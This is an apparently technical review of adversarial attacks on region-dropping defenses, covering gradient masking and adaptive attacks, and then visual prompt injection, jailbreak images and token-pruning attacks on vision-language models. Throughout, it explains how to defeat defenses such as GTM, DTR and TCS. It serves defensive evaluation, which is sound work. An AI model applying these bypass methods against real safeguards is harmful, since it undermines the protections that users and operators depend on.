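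Their main technique was Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Let $g$ be the preprocessing step and $f$ the classifier. The attacker runs the real defense to get the output, but pretends that $g$ returned its input unchanged when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The result is approximate, but over many steps it is usually good enough if $g(x)$ stays close to $x$. Chiang and colleagues broke digital watermarking this way.

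Naseer and colleagues had also used BPDA, and LGS seemed to resist it, probably because LGS darkens the patch so much that its output is no longer close to its input. Chiang and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the smoothing formula itself, which gave them enough information even though the steps that select blocks have no useful gradient. Naseer and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if it produced a particular wrong label, while Chiang and colleagues accepted any wrong label, which is easier to achieve. Even after this attack, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes LGS as the most resistant to BPDA among defenses against localized attacks.

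Randomness can hide the gradient as well. If a defense drops different pixels each time, a gradient computed for one random choice may be useless for the next. The remedy is to draw $n$ random choices $r_1, \dots, r_n$ at every step and average the gradients of the outputs $f(x; r_i)$ they produce:

$$\text{average gradient} = \frac{\nabla_x f(x; r_1) + \dots + \nabla_x f(x; r_n)}{n}$$

One of the nine papers proposed several ways to transform an image before classifying it, including dropping random pixels and filling them in again. Its strongest defenses kept accuracy above 60% in the original tests. Athalye and colleagues combined averaging with BPDA and reduced accuracy under the strongest defense to 0%.

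If AMIA masked patches at random, as has been suggested, a white-box attacker could average over all 560 possible masks when optimizing an image. The defender would need to measure how much protection remains against such an image.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a defense is masking gradients:

- Attacks that take one step do better than attacks that take many.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
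- Random search finds adversarial images where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger limit on the change doesn't make the attack more successful, or an unlimited change doesn't succeed every time.

In each case, an attacker with more freedom or information does no better than one with less, which suggests that the stronger attack isn't working properly.

### How to test a defense that drops regions

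By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defense also tested it against an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences, nearly all of which had been tested this way. They got past all thirteen with well-known techniques. The defense researchers' own attacks had usually failed because they chose the wrong objective, stopped the attack too early, or copied it from work on a different defense.

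Two of the thirteen defenses resemble region dropping. The first, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps the $k$ largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero, much as token pruning keeps the highest-scoring tokens. Small changes to the image constantly change which values are kept, so the gradient at any one point is almost useless. The original paper reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for a version that was also trained on adversarial images (adversarial training). Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 slightly different copies of each image and reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

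ME-Net, the other close parallel, drops random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Under an attack from the original paper, the ordinary version was 35% accurate and an adversarially trained version was 50% accurate. Averaging the gradient over 40 random masks at each step reduced these accuracies to 15% and 32%.

Adversarial training alone gives over 40% accuracy with the same kind of network, so adding either defense made the classifier easier to attack. This is probably because the dropping step also blocked the attack used in training, so the model never learned from strong adversarial images. Developers who add a region filter to a model with other protections should check that the combination isn't weaker than those protections alone.

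For a defense that drops image regions, the lessons from these cases suggest the following checks:

- Attack the whole system, including the scorer, the ranking and the removal step. An attack on the model alone doesn't test the filter.
- Find out which component provides the protection, and attack that first. In AMIA it would be the added instruction, which stopped more attacks than the masking did.
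- Choose an objective that matches the attacker's goal. To make a filter drop the door in the street photograph, the attack must lower the door's rank. Raising every region's score by the same amount achieves nothing.
- Replace the hard cutoff with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and also try attacks that need only the system's outputs.
- If the defense is random, average the gradient at every step. Averaging several finished images from failed attacks doesn't work nearly as well.
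- Run the attack until it stops improving, restart it from different points, and raise the limit on the change until it succeeds. The original tests of k-Winners-Take-All used only 20 to 40 steps.
- Compare the result with an attack that ignores the defense. If the adaptive attack does no better, it is probably a poor one.
- Repeat the test after any change to the defense. AmI with a new $\beta$ is a new detector and needs a new attack.

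Passing these checks wouldn't prove that a defense is secure. Tramèr and colleagues warn against reusing their attacks as templates, because someone can always build a weak defense that stops a given attack. They recommend designing simple attacks by hand for each defense, since every component added to an attack makes it harder to tell why it failed.

Re-evaluations of language-model defenses in 2025 and 2026 largely found the same pattern, with some exceptions. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every defense that relied on the model eventually failed under adaptive attack, but that an output filter allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

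### What a broken defense is still worth

A defense that fails against a white-box attacker may still stop people with less access or patience. Carlini needed a median of 25 attempts per image to get past AmI. That is easy for someone with a copy of the detector, but someone who had to submit each attempt to a working system would trigger the detector many times before succeeding. Many attackers also reuse images made for other systems, and LGS kept accuracy above 70% against attacks that did not account for it.

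*EvoDefense* (2026) reports that a defense for language models raised the average number of attack rounds from 6–9 to 15–17 on four models. The test stopped at 20 rounds, so it doesn't show what an attacker could do with more.

Athalye and colleagues argue that a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds of computing time instead of one. That is the right standard for a security primitive, since other protections can't depend on the attacker giving up. A company that wants to reduce everyday abuse can reasonably value the delay, as long as it accounts for the accuracy lost on ordinary images and doesn't relax its other safeguards.

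These failures also do not prove that every later design will fail. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses. Two did not rely on masked gradients, and the attacks did not disprove the claims made for either. Both used forms of adversarial training, and the stronger one kept 47% accuracy under attack. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked ME-Net's classifier without the pixel-dropping step, they could not get accuracy below 10%, so training on incomplete images had apparently made the classifier itself somewhat harder to fool. They stress that some versions of the ideas behind the defenses they broke may still improve robustness.

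After digital watermarking and LGS failed, Chiang and colleagues responded with the first certified defense against adversarial patches. It can prove for a given image that no patch of a certain size will change the classifier's answer, wherever the attacker places it. According to *PatchCleanser* (2021), which certifies its answers by masking, the weakness of the earlier defenses inspired many other certified defenses.

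## Gradient Token Masking: removing the most influential tokens instead

Zhang and colleagues introduced Gradient Token Masking (GTM) in *Localize and Neutralize* (ICML 2026). GTM scores each visual token in a vision-language model by its influence on the start of the model's reply, then replaces the top 5% with zeros, or about 29 of the 576 tokens in LLaVA-1.5. *Localize and Neutralize* cites AmI, which Carlini broke, as earlier work of this kind. Digital watermarking, which adaptive attacks also broke, used a similar idea, blacking out the pixels that influenced a classifier most.

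GTM mainly targets prompt injection through faint changes to the image. The attacker wants the model to produce a particular output, such as an advertisement, a link or a command to another program. This output need not be harmful, so the model's safety training may not stop it.

### Do attacks depend on a few tokens?

GTM relies on the finding that these attacks work through a small share of the visual tokens. Zhang and colleagues used the ImgHijack attack to make an image that forced Qwen2-VL to output a fixed string for many prompts. The attack could change each colour value by up to 32 out of 255. The researchers then set consecutive visual tokens to zero, measured how often the attack still worked, and repeated this from every starting position in the sequence.

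The success rate hardly changed at most positions but fell sharply at a few narrow intervals, although the perturbation covered the whole image. The same pattern appeared with an attack confined to a 100-pixel patch and with a jailbreak image.

The experiment shows that some tokens were necessary for these attacks. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a small subset of tokens is enough to sustain an attack, but they did not test the attack with only those tokens left. Their published curves cover one image for each of the three attacks, all on Qwen2-VL. They did not run the same experiment on ordinary answers, so their results do not show that attacks depend on fewer tokens than ordinary answers do. GTM needs that difference to remove an attack without also removing the evidence for an ordinary answer.

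Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *AVERT*, found a pattern that looks quite different. They compared the language model's internal representations of attacked images and their clean originals, and computed the average shift across all visual tokens. Removing the direction of that average shift from every token stopped 90% of successful attacks of one type and 54% of those modelled on ImgHijack. Removing a random direction stopped about 8%.

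Both findings could be true, since a few tokens with large changes could produce most of an average shift, or could affect later tokens as the layers mix information. But the second finding makes it less certain that an attack has to stay concentrated in a few tokens.

### Scoring tokens when the first word gives nothing away

The most direct way to find the tokens behind a forced reply is to measure how much each one affects the probability of the whole reply. If the reply consists of words $t_1, \dots, t_l$, the loss is $\mathcal{L} = -\log P(t_1, \dots, t_l)$, and the influence of visual token $e_j$ is the size of the gradient $\nabla_{e_j}\mathcal{L}$. Computing this for every reply is slow. A faster method uses only the probability of the first word.

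That shortcut fails when the forced reply and the normal reply begin with the same word. Suppose the normal answer to "Is the shop open?" is "The shop is closed" and the attacker's is "The best prices are at this website". If the model is almost certain to begin with "The", small changes to any visual token barely affect that probability, so the gradients are close to zero and give little information about the attack. Zhang and colleagues call this token alignment.

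GTM's score, $s_j$, therefore measures how much each token affects the length of $h_1$, the last-layer vector from which the model predicts the first word. This vector may contain information about the rest of the reply even when the first word is certain. Computing the score takes one forward and one backward pass, and GTM can be applied without knowing what the attacker wants.

### The ranking theorem and its assumptions

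Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to justify the score. Under token alignment, it states that

$$\|\nabla_{e_j} \mathcal{L}\|_2 = C \, s_j + O(\epsilon)$$

where $C$ is the same positive number for every token and $\epsilon$ limits how far the attack moves the visual tokens from their clean values. If this holds, ranking tokens by $s_j$ gives the same order as ranking them by the full gradient, except where two scores are close.

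Several assumptions are fairly mild, for example that the attack succeeds and that the model behaves almost linearly under small changes. The assumption that does most of the work is

$$-\sum_{i=2}^{l} \frac{\partial \Psi_i}{\partial h_1} \approx \lambda h_1$$

Here $\Psi_i$ is the log-probability of the $i$-th word as a function of $h_1$, and $\lambda$ is a positive number. The assumption means that the rest of the forced reply is sensitive to the length of $h_1$ but hardly at all to its direction. Since the score measures influence on that length, this comes close to assuming the result. Zhang and colleagues do not check the assumption on a real model.

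The proof also assumes that the image affects later words mainly through $h_1$. But a standard transformer uses the last layer's vector only to choose the next word, and later words attend to the visual tokens again in every layer. The length of $h_1$ may still help predict what follows, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this.

Even if every assumption held, the theorem would only rank tokens. It does not bound how often an attack still works after GTM removes the top 5% of tokens, so it does not make GTM a security primitive. The theorem also assumes a small perturbation, so it does not cover patches or unlimited changes to the image, although GTM stopped many of those attacks in practice.

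GTM's score had a modest measured advantage over the first-word shortcut. When the first word of the forced reply differed from the normal one, both methods left an attack success rate of 0.91%. Under token alignment, the rate was 24.55% with GTM's score and 30.91% with the shortcut. These percentages are consistent with sets of 110 attacks, in which case the difference would be seven attacks, or about one standard error if the two runs were independent.

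A larger test on the harmful requests in AdvBench gives clearer support. It used two jailbreaks that steer the beginning of the reply:

| Jailbreak | No defense | First-word shortcut | GTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraBreak | 71.54% | 13.08% | 7.88% |
| JPS | 97.69% | 31.54% | 20.19% |

An attacker can often choose a target that begins with a likely first word. Neither jailbreak was designed to evade GTM, yet one in five JPS attempts succeeded against it.

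### Attack success, accuracy and running time

GTM did much better against standard prompt injection. On Qwen2-VL, it reduced the success rate of VMA, an attack that optimizes an image for one known prompt, from 90.54% to 0%, averaged over five goals. The rate fell from 99.09% to 1.64% on Phi-3-Vision and from 99.64% to 1.27% on LLaVA-1.5. GTM's weakest result against ImgHijack was for a patch whose position varied, where the attack's success rate fell from 48.18% to 13.64%.

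DiffPure, which redraws every image with a generative diffusion model, reduced the success rate of all these attacks to 0%. GTM's main advantage over DiffPure is therefore speed. A reply took an average of 3.28 seconds without a defense, 3.50 with GTM and 7.22 with DiffPure.

GTM harms ordinary answers more than the paper's main text suggests. Zhang and colleagues report "virtually no performance degradation" on MM-Vet, a benchmark of open-ended questions about images, but in their appendix Qwen2-VL's score falls from 62.3 to 56.8. Accuracy on HR-Bench-4K, which tests small details in very large images, fell from 67.62% to 61.75%.

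Nguyen and colleagues later ran the published GTM code on four models. They propose a competing defense, but their results largely confirm that GTM stops attacks that don't account for it. The table shows attack success averaged over four kinds of prompt injection. The last column shows the share of its original score that each model kept, averaged over thirteen benchmarks.

| Model | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, GTM | MM-Vet, no defense | MM-Vet, GTM | Performance kept |
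|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 86.1% | 1.8% | 62.4 | 53.7 | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.1% | 0.6% | 67.4 | 65.3 | 91.2% |
| LLaVA (13B) | 90.1% | 0.1% | 35.8 | 28.3 | 80.3% |
| InternVL2.5 | 87.8% | 0.1% | 62.2 | 60.6 | 95.4% |

The damage depends heavily on the task. On Qwen2-VL, the captioning score fell only from 99.8 to 99.1, but the score on a benchmark of web pages fell from 60.7 to 36.8. GTM removes 5% of the tokens from every image, attacked or not, and on a page full of text those tokens may hold the words the user is asking about. This is a serious drawback for assistants that read screenshots, which are also an obvious target for prompt injection.

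GTM was weaker on a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. ImgHijack succeeded 95.2% of the time without a defense and 10.8% with GTM. In the worst setting, a forced string with changes of up to 64 steps, the attack still succeeded 38.2% of the time with GTM. Nguyen and colleagues also found that GTM increased average running time by 19% over the undefended model, compared with about 7% in the original paper.

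Stopping the forced output does not always restore the right answer. Across the four models with GTM, a language-model judge accepted the answers to 63.2% of attacked inputs. Many of the rejected answers were to questions about objects that were not in the picture. When asked about the breed of a dog in a photograph of a baseball player, the model with GTM answered that it was a Dalmatian. The undefended model had replied that there was no dog when shown the clean image. The attack counts as a failure because the attacker's string never appeared, but the user still gets a false answer.

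### Attacks that account for the masking

*Localize and Neutralize* leaves adaptive attackers to future work in its conclusion, but an appendix tests three strategies for attackers with full knowledge of GTM. In the first, the attacker adds a penalty on the scores of the top-ranked tokens, which should shift the attack's influence to other tokens. In the second, the attacker applies GTM at every optimization step, so that the image has to work with its most influential tokens removed. The table shows success rates for jailbreak images.

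| Largest change per colour value | No defense | GTM, ordinary attack | GTM, penalty on top scores | GTM, masking at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 steps | 82.73% | 0.91% | 4.55% | 19.09% |
| 64 steps | 68.18% | 0.00% | 26.36% | 31.82% |

GTM still stops most of these attacks, but attack success rates do not stay near zero when the attacker knows about the defense. The true rates could be higher, because the tests show some of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. Without a defense, the attack succeeded less often when it could change the image more, so the optimization was probably incomplete. The third strategy replaced the hard cutoff with a smooth approximation, and its loss did not fall meaningfully even after 10,000 steps. This may be because the approximation was poor, rather than because the defense is robust. Zhang and colleagues do not report adaptive versions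 of VMA or ImgHijack, the attacks against which GTM did best.

Nguyen and colleagues did not run adaptive attacks on GTM either. They ran them on their own defense, AVERT, which removes unusual directions from the visual tokens when an answer seems to depend on those directions. When they optimized images to survive that removal, the attack success rate on Qwen2-VL rose from under 1% to between 23% and 26%.

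### If an attack used more tokens than GTM removes

In a hypothetical case, suppose an attack on LLaVA-1.5 draws equally on a set of visual tokens and still works when 80% of its influence remains. GTM can remove up to 29 tokens, which stops the attack if it depends on only those 29. But if the attack depends on 145 tokens, about a quarter of the image, GTM removes at most 20% of the influence and the attack succeeds.

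If the attacker spread the influence over all 576 tokens, GTM would have to mask more than 115 of them to stop the attack. Zhang and colleagues chose 5% because masking more added little protection and reduced MM-Vet scores further. Hayes bypassed digital watermarking with a similar attack that scattered the altered pixels.

Real tokens do not contribute equally or independently, and spreading an attack across many tokens may weaken it. The penalty on top scores is the closest test of this so far, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how many tokens the resulting images depended on. Repeating the sliding-window experiment on those images would show whether the influence had spread.

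An attacker might also make changes that give harmless tokens very high scores. These decoys could use up the 5% and leave the real attack in place. If the decoys were the tokens for the door's "closed" notice, GTM would delete the evidence.

### Dynamic Token Reweighting

A defense can also weaken tokens without deleting them. In *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025) give each visual token a weight $\alpha_j$ between 0 and 1. They choose the weights separately for each input, using the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

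They first compare the model's internal vectors for 32 harmless and 32 harmful text prompts. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $d$ that points from "refuse" toward "answer". Dynamic Token Reweighting (DTR) then looks for weights that minimize

$$\frac{f(\alpha) \cdot d}{\|d\|} + \lambda \, \|f(1) - f(\alpha)\|_2$$

where $f(\alpha)$ is the model's internal vector for the weighted input and $f(1)$ is the vector with every weight at one. The first term moves the model toward refusal. The second keeps the vector close to the original, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. On an ordinary question, changing the weights should do little to make the model refuse, so they should stay high. DTR can also delete the tokens with the lowest weights to save time.

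DTR reduced the success rate of the strongest attack in HADES, a jailbreak benchmark, from 80.8% to 9.1% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 56.9% to 15.9% on a version built on Llama 2. On the second model, the MM-Vet score for recognition did not change, but the score for mathematics fell from 29.2 to 23.8. Replies took about 10% longer on average.

Jiang and colleagues argue that weighting tokens separately preserves more of the image than weakening them all equally, but their example is unconvincing. They marked the mention of a fire extinguisher as a hallucination in the reply produced with uniform weights of 0.5, yet they marked the DTR reply as accurate even though it also mentions one.

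DTR is narrower than GTM because it depends on refusal, while GTM's score does not depend on whether the output is harmful. A model would not normally refuse to produce an advertisement or an unrelated caption, so there is no clear reason to expect DTR to suppress attacks that force these outputs.

Jiang and colleagues also tested DTR against an adaptive attack, using images optimized to look harmless by DTR's own measure. These images raised the attack success rate against DTR from 12% to 18%. Without DTR, the same images succeeded 68% of the time. The test covered 50 examples on one model, so the increase amounts to three more successful attacks.

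## Attacks that change which regions a model keeps

Token pruning gives the most direct evidence on whether an attacker can control what a relevance filter keeps. FastV and similar methods score visual tokens and discard the lowest-scoring ones, so researchers can attack that scoring. Engineers built these methods for speed and did not claim they would resist attack. In 2026, several groups made images that a model reads correctly with every token but misreads after pruning.

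### When an attacker cannot change the kept set

Suppose no permitted change to the image can move any region's score by more than $\eta$. Let $s_{(k)}$ be the lowest score kept on the clean image and $s_{(k+1)}$ the highest score dropped. After an attack, every kept region still scores at least $s_{(k)} - \eta$, and every dropped region scores at most $s_{(k+1)} + \eta$. The filter therefore keeps the same regions if $s_{(k)} - \eta > s_{(k+1)} + \eta$, or

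$$s_{(k)} - s_{(k+1)} > 2\eta$$

If two regions' relevance scores differ by less than $2\eta$, an attacker who can raise the lower score by $\eta$ and lower the higher one by $\eta$ can reverse their ranking.

In the street photograph, the shop name scores 0.120, the door 0.070, the pedestrian 0.040 and the parked car 0.030. Let $\eta$ be 0.012. A filter that keeps two regions is safe, because the gap between the door and the pedestrian is 0.030, which is more than $2\eta = 0.024$. If the filter keeps three regions, the attacker could swap the pedestrian for the car, because their scores are only 0.010 apart. Lowering the pedestrian's score to 0.028 and raising the car's to 0.042 would be enough.

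The filter keeps the door in both cases. When it keeps three regions, the door is dropped only if at least one region outside the top three ends up scoring higher than it, and the best of those starts 0.040 below the door. In general, region $i$ is sure to be kept if $s_i - s_{(k+1)} > 2\eta$. This guarantee is weaker than one for the whole kept set, but it may be enough if the evidence has a high score.

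This gap is small for attention scores because they sum to at most one, so the $k$-th highest can't exceed $1/k$. When FastV keeps about 115 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens, the lowest kept score is at most 0.0087, and $\eta$ would have to be below about 0.0043 even in the best case. The gap between two neighbouring tokens in a long ranking is usually far smaller.

A defender sees only the received image, which may already contain an attack. The condition still works because a limit on how far scores can move from the clean image to the attacked one also applies in reverse. If the gap on the received image exceeds $2\eta$, the clean image would have produced the same kept set. A system could refuse to filter when the gap is too small, although an attacker could then try to cause refusals.

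All of this depends on a proven value of $\eta$ for the vision encoder and every layer that runs before the ranking. Published attacks on pruning measure how far rankings move, so they can show that a claimed limit is too optimistic but cannot prove that a limit holds.

### Why noise hurts a pruned model more

In *Less Is More — Until It Breaks* (January 2026), Zhang and colleagues first tested how random noise affects pruned models. They pruned tokens at the second layer of the language model and used questions from POPE, the object-presence benchmark. The fewer tokens the model kept, the more accuracy it lost to the same noise.

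Noise could cause this loss by changing which tokens survive or by damaging the tokens' contents. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave the model the noisy image but made it keep the tokens it had selected from the clean image. Accuracy returned almost to the clean level, so most of the loss came from the changed ranking. With stronger noise, more tokens from the bottom 100 of the clean ranking entered the top 100.

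The experiment used random noise, which does little damage to the contents of tokens. A deliberate attack can damage the contents as well as the ranking, so restoring the clean ranking might recover less. The noise also did limited harm, lowering LLaVA's accuracy from 88.4% to 79.1% when the model kept 20% of its tokens and by only about two points when it kept all of them.

### The Compression-Aware Attack

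The Compression-Aware Attack (CAA) aims to make a model fail only when pruning is on. In its main version, the attacker has white-box access to the model and knows the question and the pruning settings. CAA alters only the regions the model ranks least important to the question, so the pixels showing the evidence stay the same. The altered regions move up the ranking and push out the evidence, but contain little that helps the model answer.

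The table shows accuracy with FastV when each colour value in the altered regions could change by up to 32 steps out of 255. MME is a broad test of perception and reasoning.

| Model and benchmark | Clean, all tokens | Clean, 20% kept | Attacked, all tokens | Attacked, 20% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, POPE | 97.8% | 88.4% | 92.0% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, POPE | 95.5% | 82.0% | 87.5% | 6.1% |
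| LLaVA, TextVQA | 88.2% | 74.3% | 73.5% | 21.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, TextVQA | 91.4% | 66.6% | 85.9% | 19.2% |
| LLaVA, MME | 87.1% | 83.6% | 80.7% | 48.2% |

LLaVA still answered 92.0% of the POPE questions correctly from the attacked images when it kept every token, so the images still contained evidence the model could use. Zhang and colleagues found that the attack disrupted the ranking at the layer it targeted, but later layers shifted attention back to the evidence. Pruning prevents that recovery because it removes the evidence before those layers can use it.

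The drops in score look larger than they would on the ordinary benchmarks because the researchers kept only questions that the model answered differently with and without the image. On a yes/no question, a model that loses the visual evidence will therefore tend to give the opposite of its usual answer. Without any image, LLaVA would score only about 2% on these POPE questions, compared with roughly 50% for random guessing. The same effect explains how Qwen2.5-VL could fall to 6.1%.

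Keeping more tokens reduces the attack's effect but doesn't prevent it. When the models kept half of the tokens, CAA lowered accuracy on POPE from 95.2% to 60.5% for LLaVA and from 93.3% to 37.9% for Qwen2.5-VL. When LLaVA kept only 10%, CAA lowered its accuracy from 74.0% to 15.9%.

A more selective relevance score did not prevent the attack either. SparseVLM scores relevance using only the prompt words most related to the image. With this method, CAA lowered LLaVA's accuracy on POPE from 67.9% to 32.2%, while LLaVA scored 90.0% on the same images when it kept all tokens. The published results for a third pruning method, PDrop, are harder to interpret because two different LLaVA models have the same accuracy under attack on POPE to four digits, which suggests a copying error.

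An attacker who only wants wrong answers doesn't need pruning. An ordinary white-box attack under the same limit lowered LLaVA's accuracy on POPE to 12.1% with all tokens and 12.7% with pruning. CAA does less damage to LLaVA, but a developer who tests the full model and deploys the pruned one could miss it entirely. CAA also shows that pruning can cause a failure by itself.

### Attacking a model the attacker cannot inspect

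The black-box version of CAA does not require the target model's parameters or pruning settings. The attacker optimizes an image on a different model and estimates how many tokens the target keeps, for example from its documentation or response times. Models often differ in which regions they treat as unimportant, so the attack adds a border unrelated to any question and makes the pruning step keep it.

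When Qwen2.5-VL kept 20% of its tokens after layer 2, adversarial images made on LLaVA cut its accuracy on POPE by 53%, relative to its accuracy on clean images with the same pruning. With LLaVA pruned the same way, images made on Qwen2.5-VL cut its accuracy by 58%. When the models kept all their tokens, Qwen2.5-VL lost 14% of its accuracy and LLaVA lost 19%. Across a range of models and settings, the loss averaged 30 percentage points more with pruning than without it.

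These images are much easier to notice than those from the white-box attack. The border takes up about 30% of the visual patches, and its pixels can change by any amount. Zhang and colleagues argue that the border could pass for a natural margin. They do not report whether cropping borders before processing an image could stop the attack.

They also compared the attack with two methods that query the target to find an adversarial image. Those methods lowered accuracy with pruning on POPE by only 6% to 16%, but they were limited to 600 queries per image and often need tens of thousands. The comparison suggests that transfer is more practical when queries are limited, but it doesn't show that query-based attacks fail in general.

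### Removing suspicious regions

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a defender who knows how CAA works could remove the altered regions before the model runs. They separately tried removing the regions LLaVA ranked lowest, those Qwen2.5-VL ranked lowest, random regions, and those LLaVA ranked highest. The table gives LLaVA's accuracy in each case.

| Regions removed | Clean, all tokens | Clean, pruned | Attacked, all tokens | Attacked, pruned |
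|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 84.1% | 95.4% | 33.7% |
| Least important, LLaVA's ranking | 95.4% | 83.6% | 91.2% | 34.2% |
| Least important, Qwen's ranking | 93.6% | 80.6% | 92.3% | 39.8% |
| Random | 94.2% | 81.9% | 92.7% | 40.4% |
| Most important, LLaVA's ranking | 85.0% | 65.5% | 93.5% | 66.9% |

Removing the regions that LLaVA ranks lowest, as AMIA's logic suggests, recovers only half a point. The attack has moved its regions up that ranking, so the defense removes other regions instead. Qwen's ranking does somewhat better because the attacker did not optimize against it, but the two models disagree about which regions are unimportant. Random removal does at least as well as either ranking and keeps more clean accuracy than the defense that uses Qwen.

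Removing the highest-ranked regions works much better on attacked images, because many of those regions come from the attacker. On clean images, it deletes the evidence, as digital watermarking did. With pruning, the defended model is slightly more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones.

This rule would still improve average accuracy if more than about 36% of images contained the attack, because it gains 33.2 points on attacked images and loses 18.5 on clean ones. Few ordinary services would face attacks that often. Turning pruning off gives higher accuracy on both kinds of image, 97.7% on clean and 95.4% on attacked, but removes the saving in computation.

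These results may overstate how well the defenses work, because the researchers did not optimize new attacks against them. An attacker who expected the system to delete the highest-ranked regions could try to make the altered regions rank just below the cutoff.

Detection did not solve the problem either. One detector compared each image with slightly blurred, rotated or compressed copies, but the results for clean and attacked images overlapped heavily. Another checked for changes in the model's answers and did little better than chance. A defender could instead run the model with and without pruning and compare the answers, which would expose any failure that pruning alone had caused. But this takes more computation than running the full model alone, and it would miss an attack that produced the same wrong answer both times, as Carlini's did against AmI.

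### CIRA: an attack that does not need the question

The white-box version of CAA needs the question and the whole model. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) presents the Compression-Induced Risk Attack (CIRA), which needs white-box access only to the vision encoder. The attacker knows a range for the number of tokens kept, but not the language model, the question or the pruning method.

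Li and colleagues measure compression-specific failures. They start with questions that the model answers correctly from the clean image, both with and without pruning. An attack causes a compression-specific failure if the model answers correctly from the altered image with all tokens but wrongly after pruning. These conditions exclude attacks that break the full model and errors that pruning causes on clean images.

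Before building CIRA, they tested whether changing the kept tokens could correct such failures. They took images from an earlier attack on LLaVA's vision encoder and used VisionZip, which keeps some tokens individually and merges the rest. They held the attacked image and the number of tokens fixed, then replaced 7.5% of the individually kept tokens with merged ones. The table shows how many failures each kind of swap corrected.

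| Tokens brought back | Tokens taken out | Failures corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 17.4% |
| Those that best support the right answer | Random | 33.4% |
| Random | Those that least support it | 28.0% |
| Those that best support the right answer | Those that least support it | 42.0% |

This is stronger evidence than the noise experiment, because it uses real adversarial images and changes only which tokens the model keeps. The researchers needed the right answer to choose the swaps, so the method is not a usable defense. More than half of the failures remained even with the swaps. Restoring tokens helped less when the attack had changed their contents more. It raised the share of cases corrected by 20.5 points in the third with the least change and by 10.3 points in the third with the most.

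CIRA therefore tries to reverse the encoder's ranking while preserving the contents of the evidence it displaces. It can change each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255, an eighth of the limit in CAA's main tests. Li and colleagues made one altered image for each clean image and reused it with four pruning methods, each keeping 32, 64, 128 or 192 of LLaVA's 576 tokens.

Compression-specific failures averaged 20.35% across all settings, rising from 12.0% when the model kept 192 tokens to 28.8% when it kept 32. When the model kept all tokens, the attack caused errors on 6.92% of the questions it had answered correctly before the attack. The next table averages over the four token counts.

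| Pruning method | POPE | TextVQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionZip | 17.8% | 22.2% | 14.7% |
| VisPruner | 13.1% | 17.1% | 14.7% |
| PruMerge | 29.3% | 39.4% | 27.2% |
| FastV | 16.6% | 20.0% | 12.2% |

FastV is the closest of the four to a relevance filter, because it ranks tokens using attention inside the language model. The other three depend on attention inside the vision encoder, which CIRA attacks directly. CIRA still caused failures with FastV, so an attacker can influence which tokens a language model keeps even when the user's prompt is secret.

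Overall accuracy fell less than in the CAA experiments. When FastV kept 64 tokens, CIRA lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 74.7% to 61.0% on POPE and from 44.7% to 33.5% on TextVQA. The CIRA tests allowed much smaller pixel changes and used random samples of the benchmarks, including questions that a model can sometimes answer without the image.

On newer models, CIRA's effect depended heavily on the task. For Qwen3-VL-8B, compression-specific failures averaged between 5% and 11% on POPE, depending on the pruning method, and between 31% and 50% on TextVQA. But pruning had already reduced its average TextVQA accuracy on clean images from 88.6% to between 32% and 43%, and the high failure rates apply only to the questions that the pruned model could still answer. Li and colleagues optimized new images for each model's encoder, so these tests do not measure transfer from one model to another.

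### Ranking the same image from four positions

Li and colleagues propose a defense called Translation-Consensus Selection (TCS). It ranks the tokens of the original image and of three copies, one shifted seven pixels horizontally, one vertically and one both ways. Seven pixels is half the width of a patch. TCS then lines up the scores with the original positions and turns each rank into a number from 0 to 1:

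$$q_i^{(v)} = 1 - \frac{r_i^{(v)} - 1}{N - 1}$$

Here $r_i^{(v)}$ is the rank of token $i$ in copy $v$, where 1 is the highest, and $N$ is the number of tokens. TCS averages the four values for each token and keeps the tokens with the highest averages. The language model still receives the contents of these tokens from the unshifted image.

Suppose an attack on a six-token image makes the road rank first in the original position, but the road ranks fifth in each shifted copy. Its values are 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which average 0.40. If the door ranks fourth in the original and second in each copy, its average is 0.70, so TCS places it above the road.

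TCS works against ordinary CIRA because most of the tokens that CIRA promotes rank highly in only one position. When the model kept 32 tokens, 88.0% of the promoted tokens made the top 32 in just one of the four copies. Clean rankings were more stable, but only 20.0% of the tokens in the clean top 32 stayed there in all four copies. A shift of half a patch can therefore change which tokens the model keeps even without an attack.

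Li and colleagues then made an adaptive version of CIRA that accounts for all four positions, with the same access and the same limit on pixel changes. The table gives compression-specific failures on LLaVA with VisionZip, averaged over three benchmarks and four token counts.

| Attack | Without TCS | With TCS |
|---|---|---|
| CIRA | 18.22% | 3.39% |
| Adaptive CIRA | 17.04% | 12.70% |

TCS prevents about four-fifths of the failures caused by an attack designed without regard to it, but only about a quarter of those caused by an adaptive attack, which is designed with TCS in mind. At the larger token counts, TCS offers almost no protection from the adaptive attack. When the model kept 128 tokens on POPE, the failure rate was 10.07% without TCS and 10.71% with it.

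Even this limited protection may be useful, because an attacker who has not planned for TCS will mostly fail and the defense's drawbacks are small. On clean images, it changed average accuracy by about half a point or less on each benchmark. It runs the vision encoder on four copies of the image instead of one, but adds no work for the language model.

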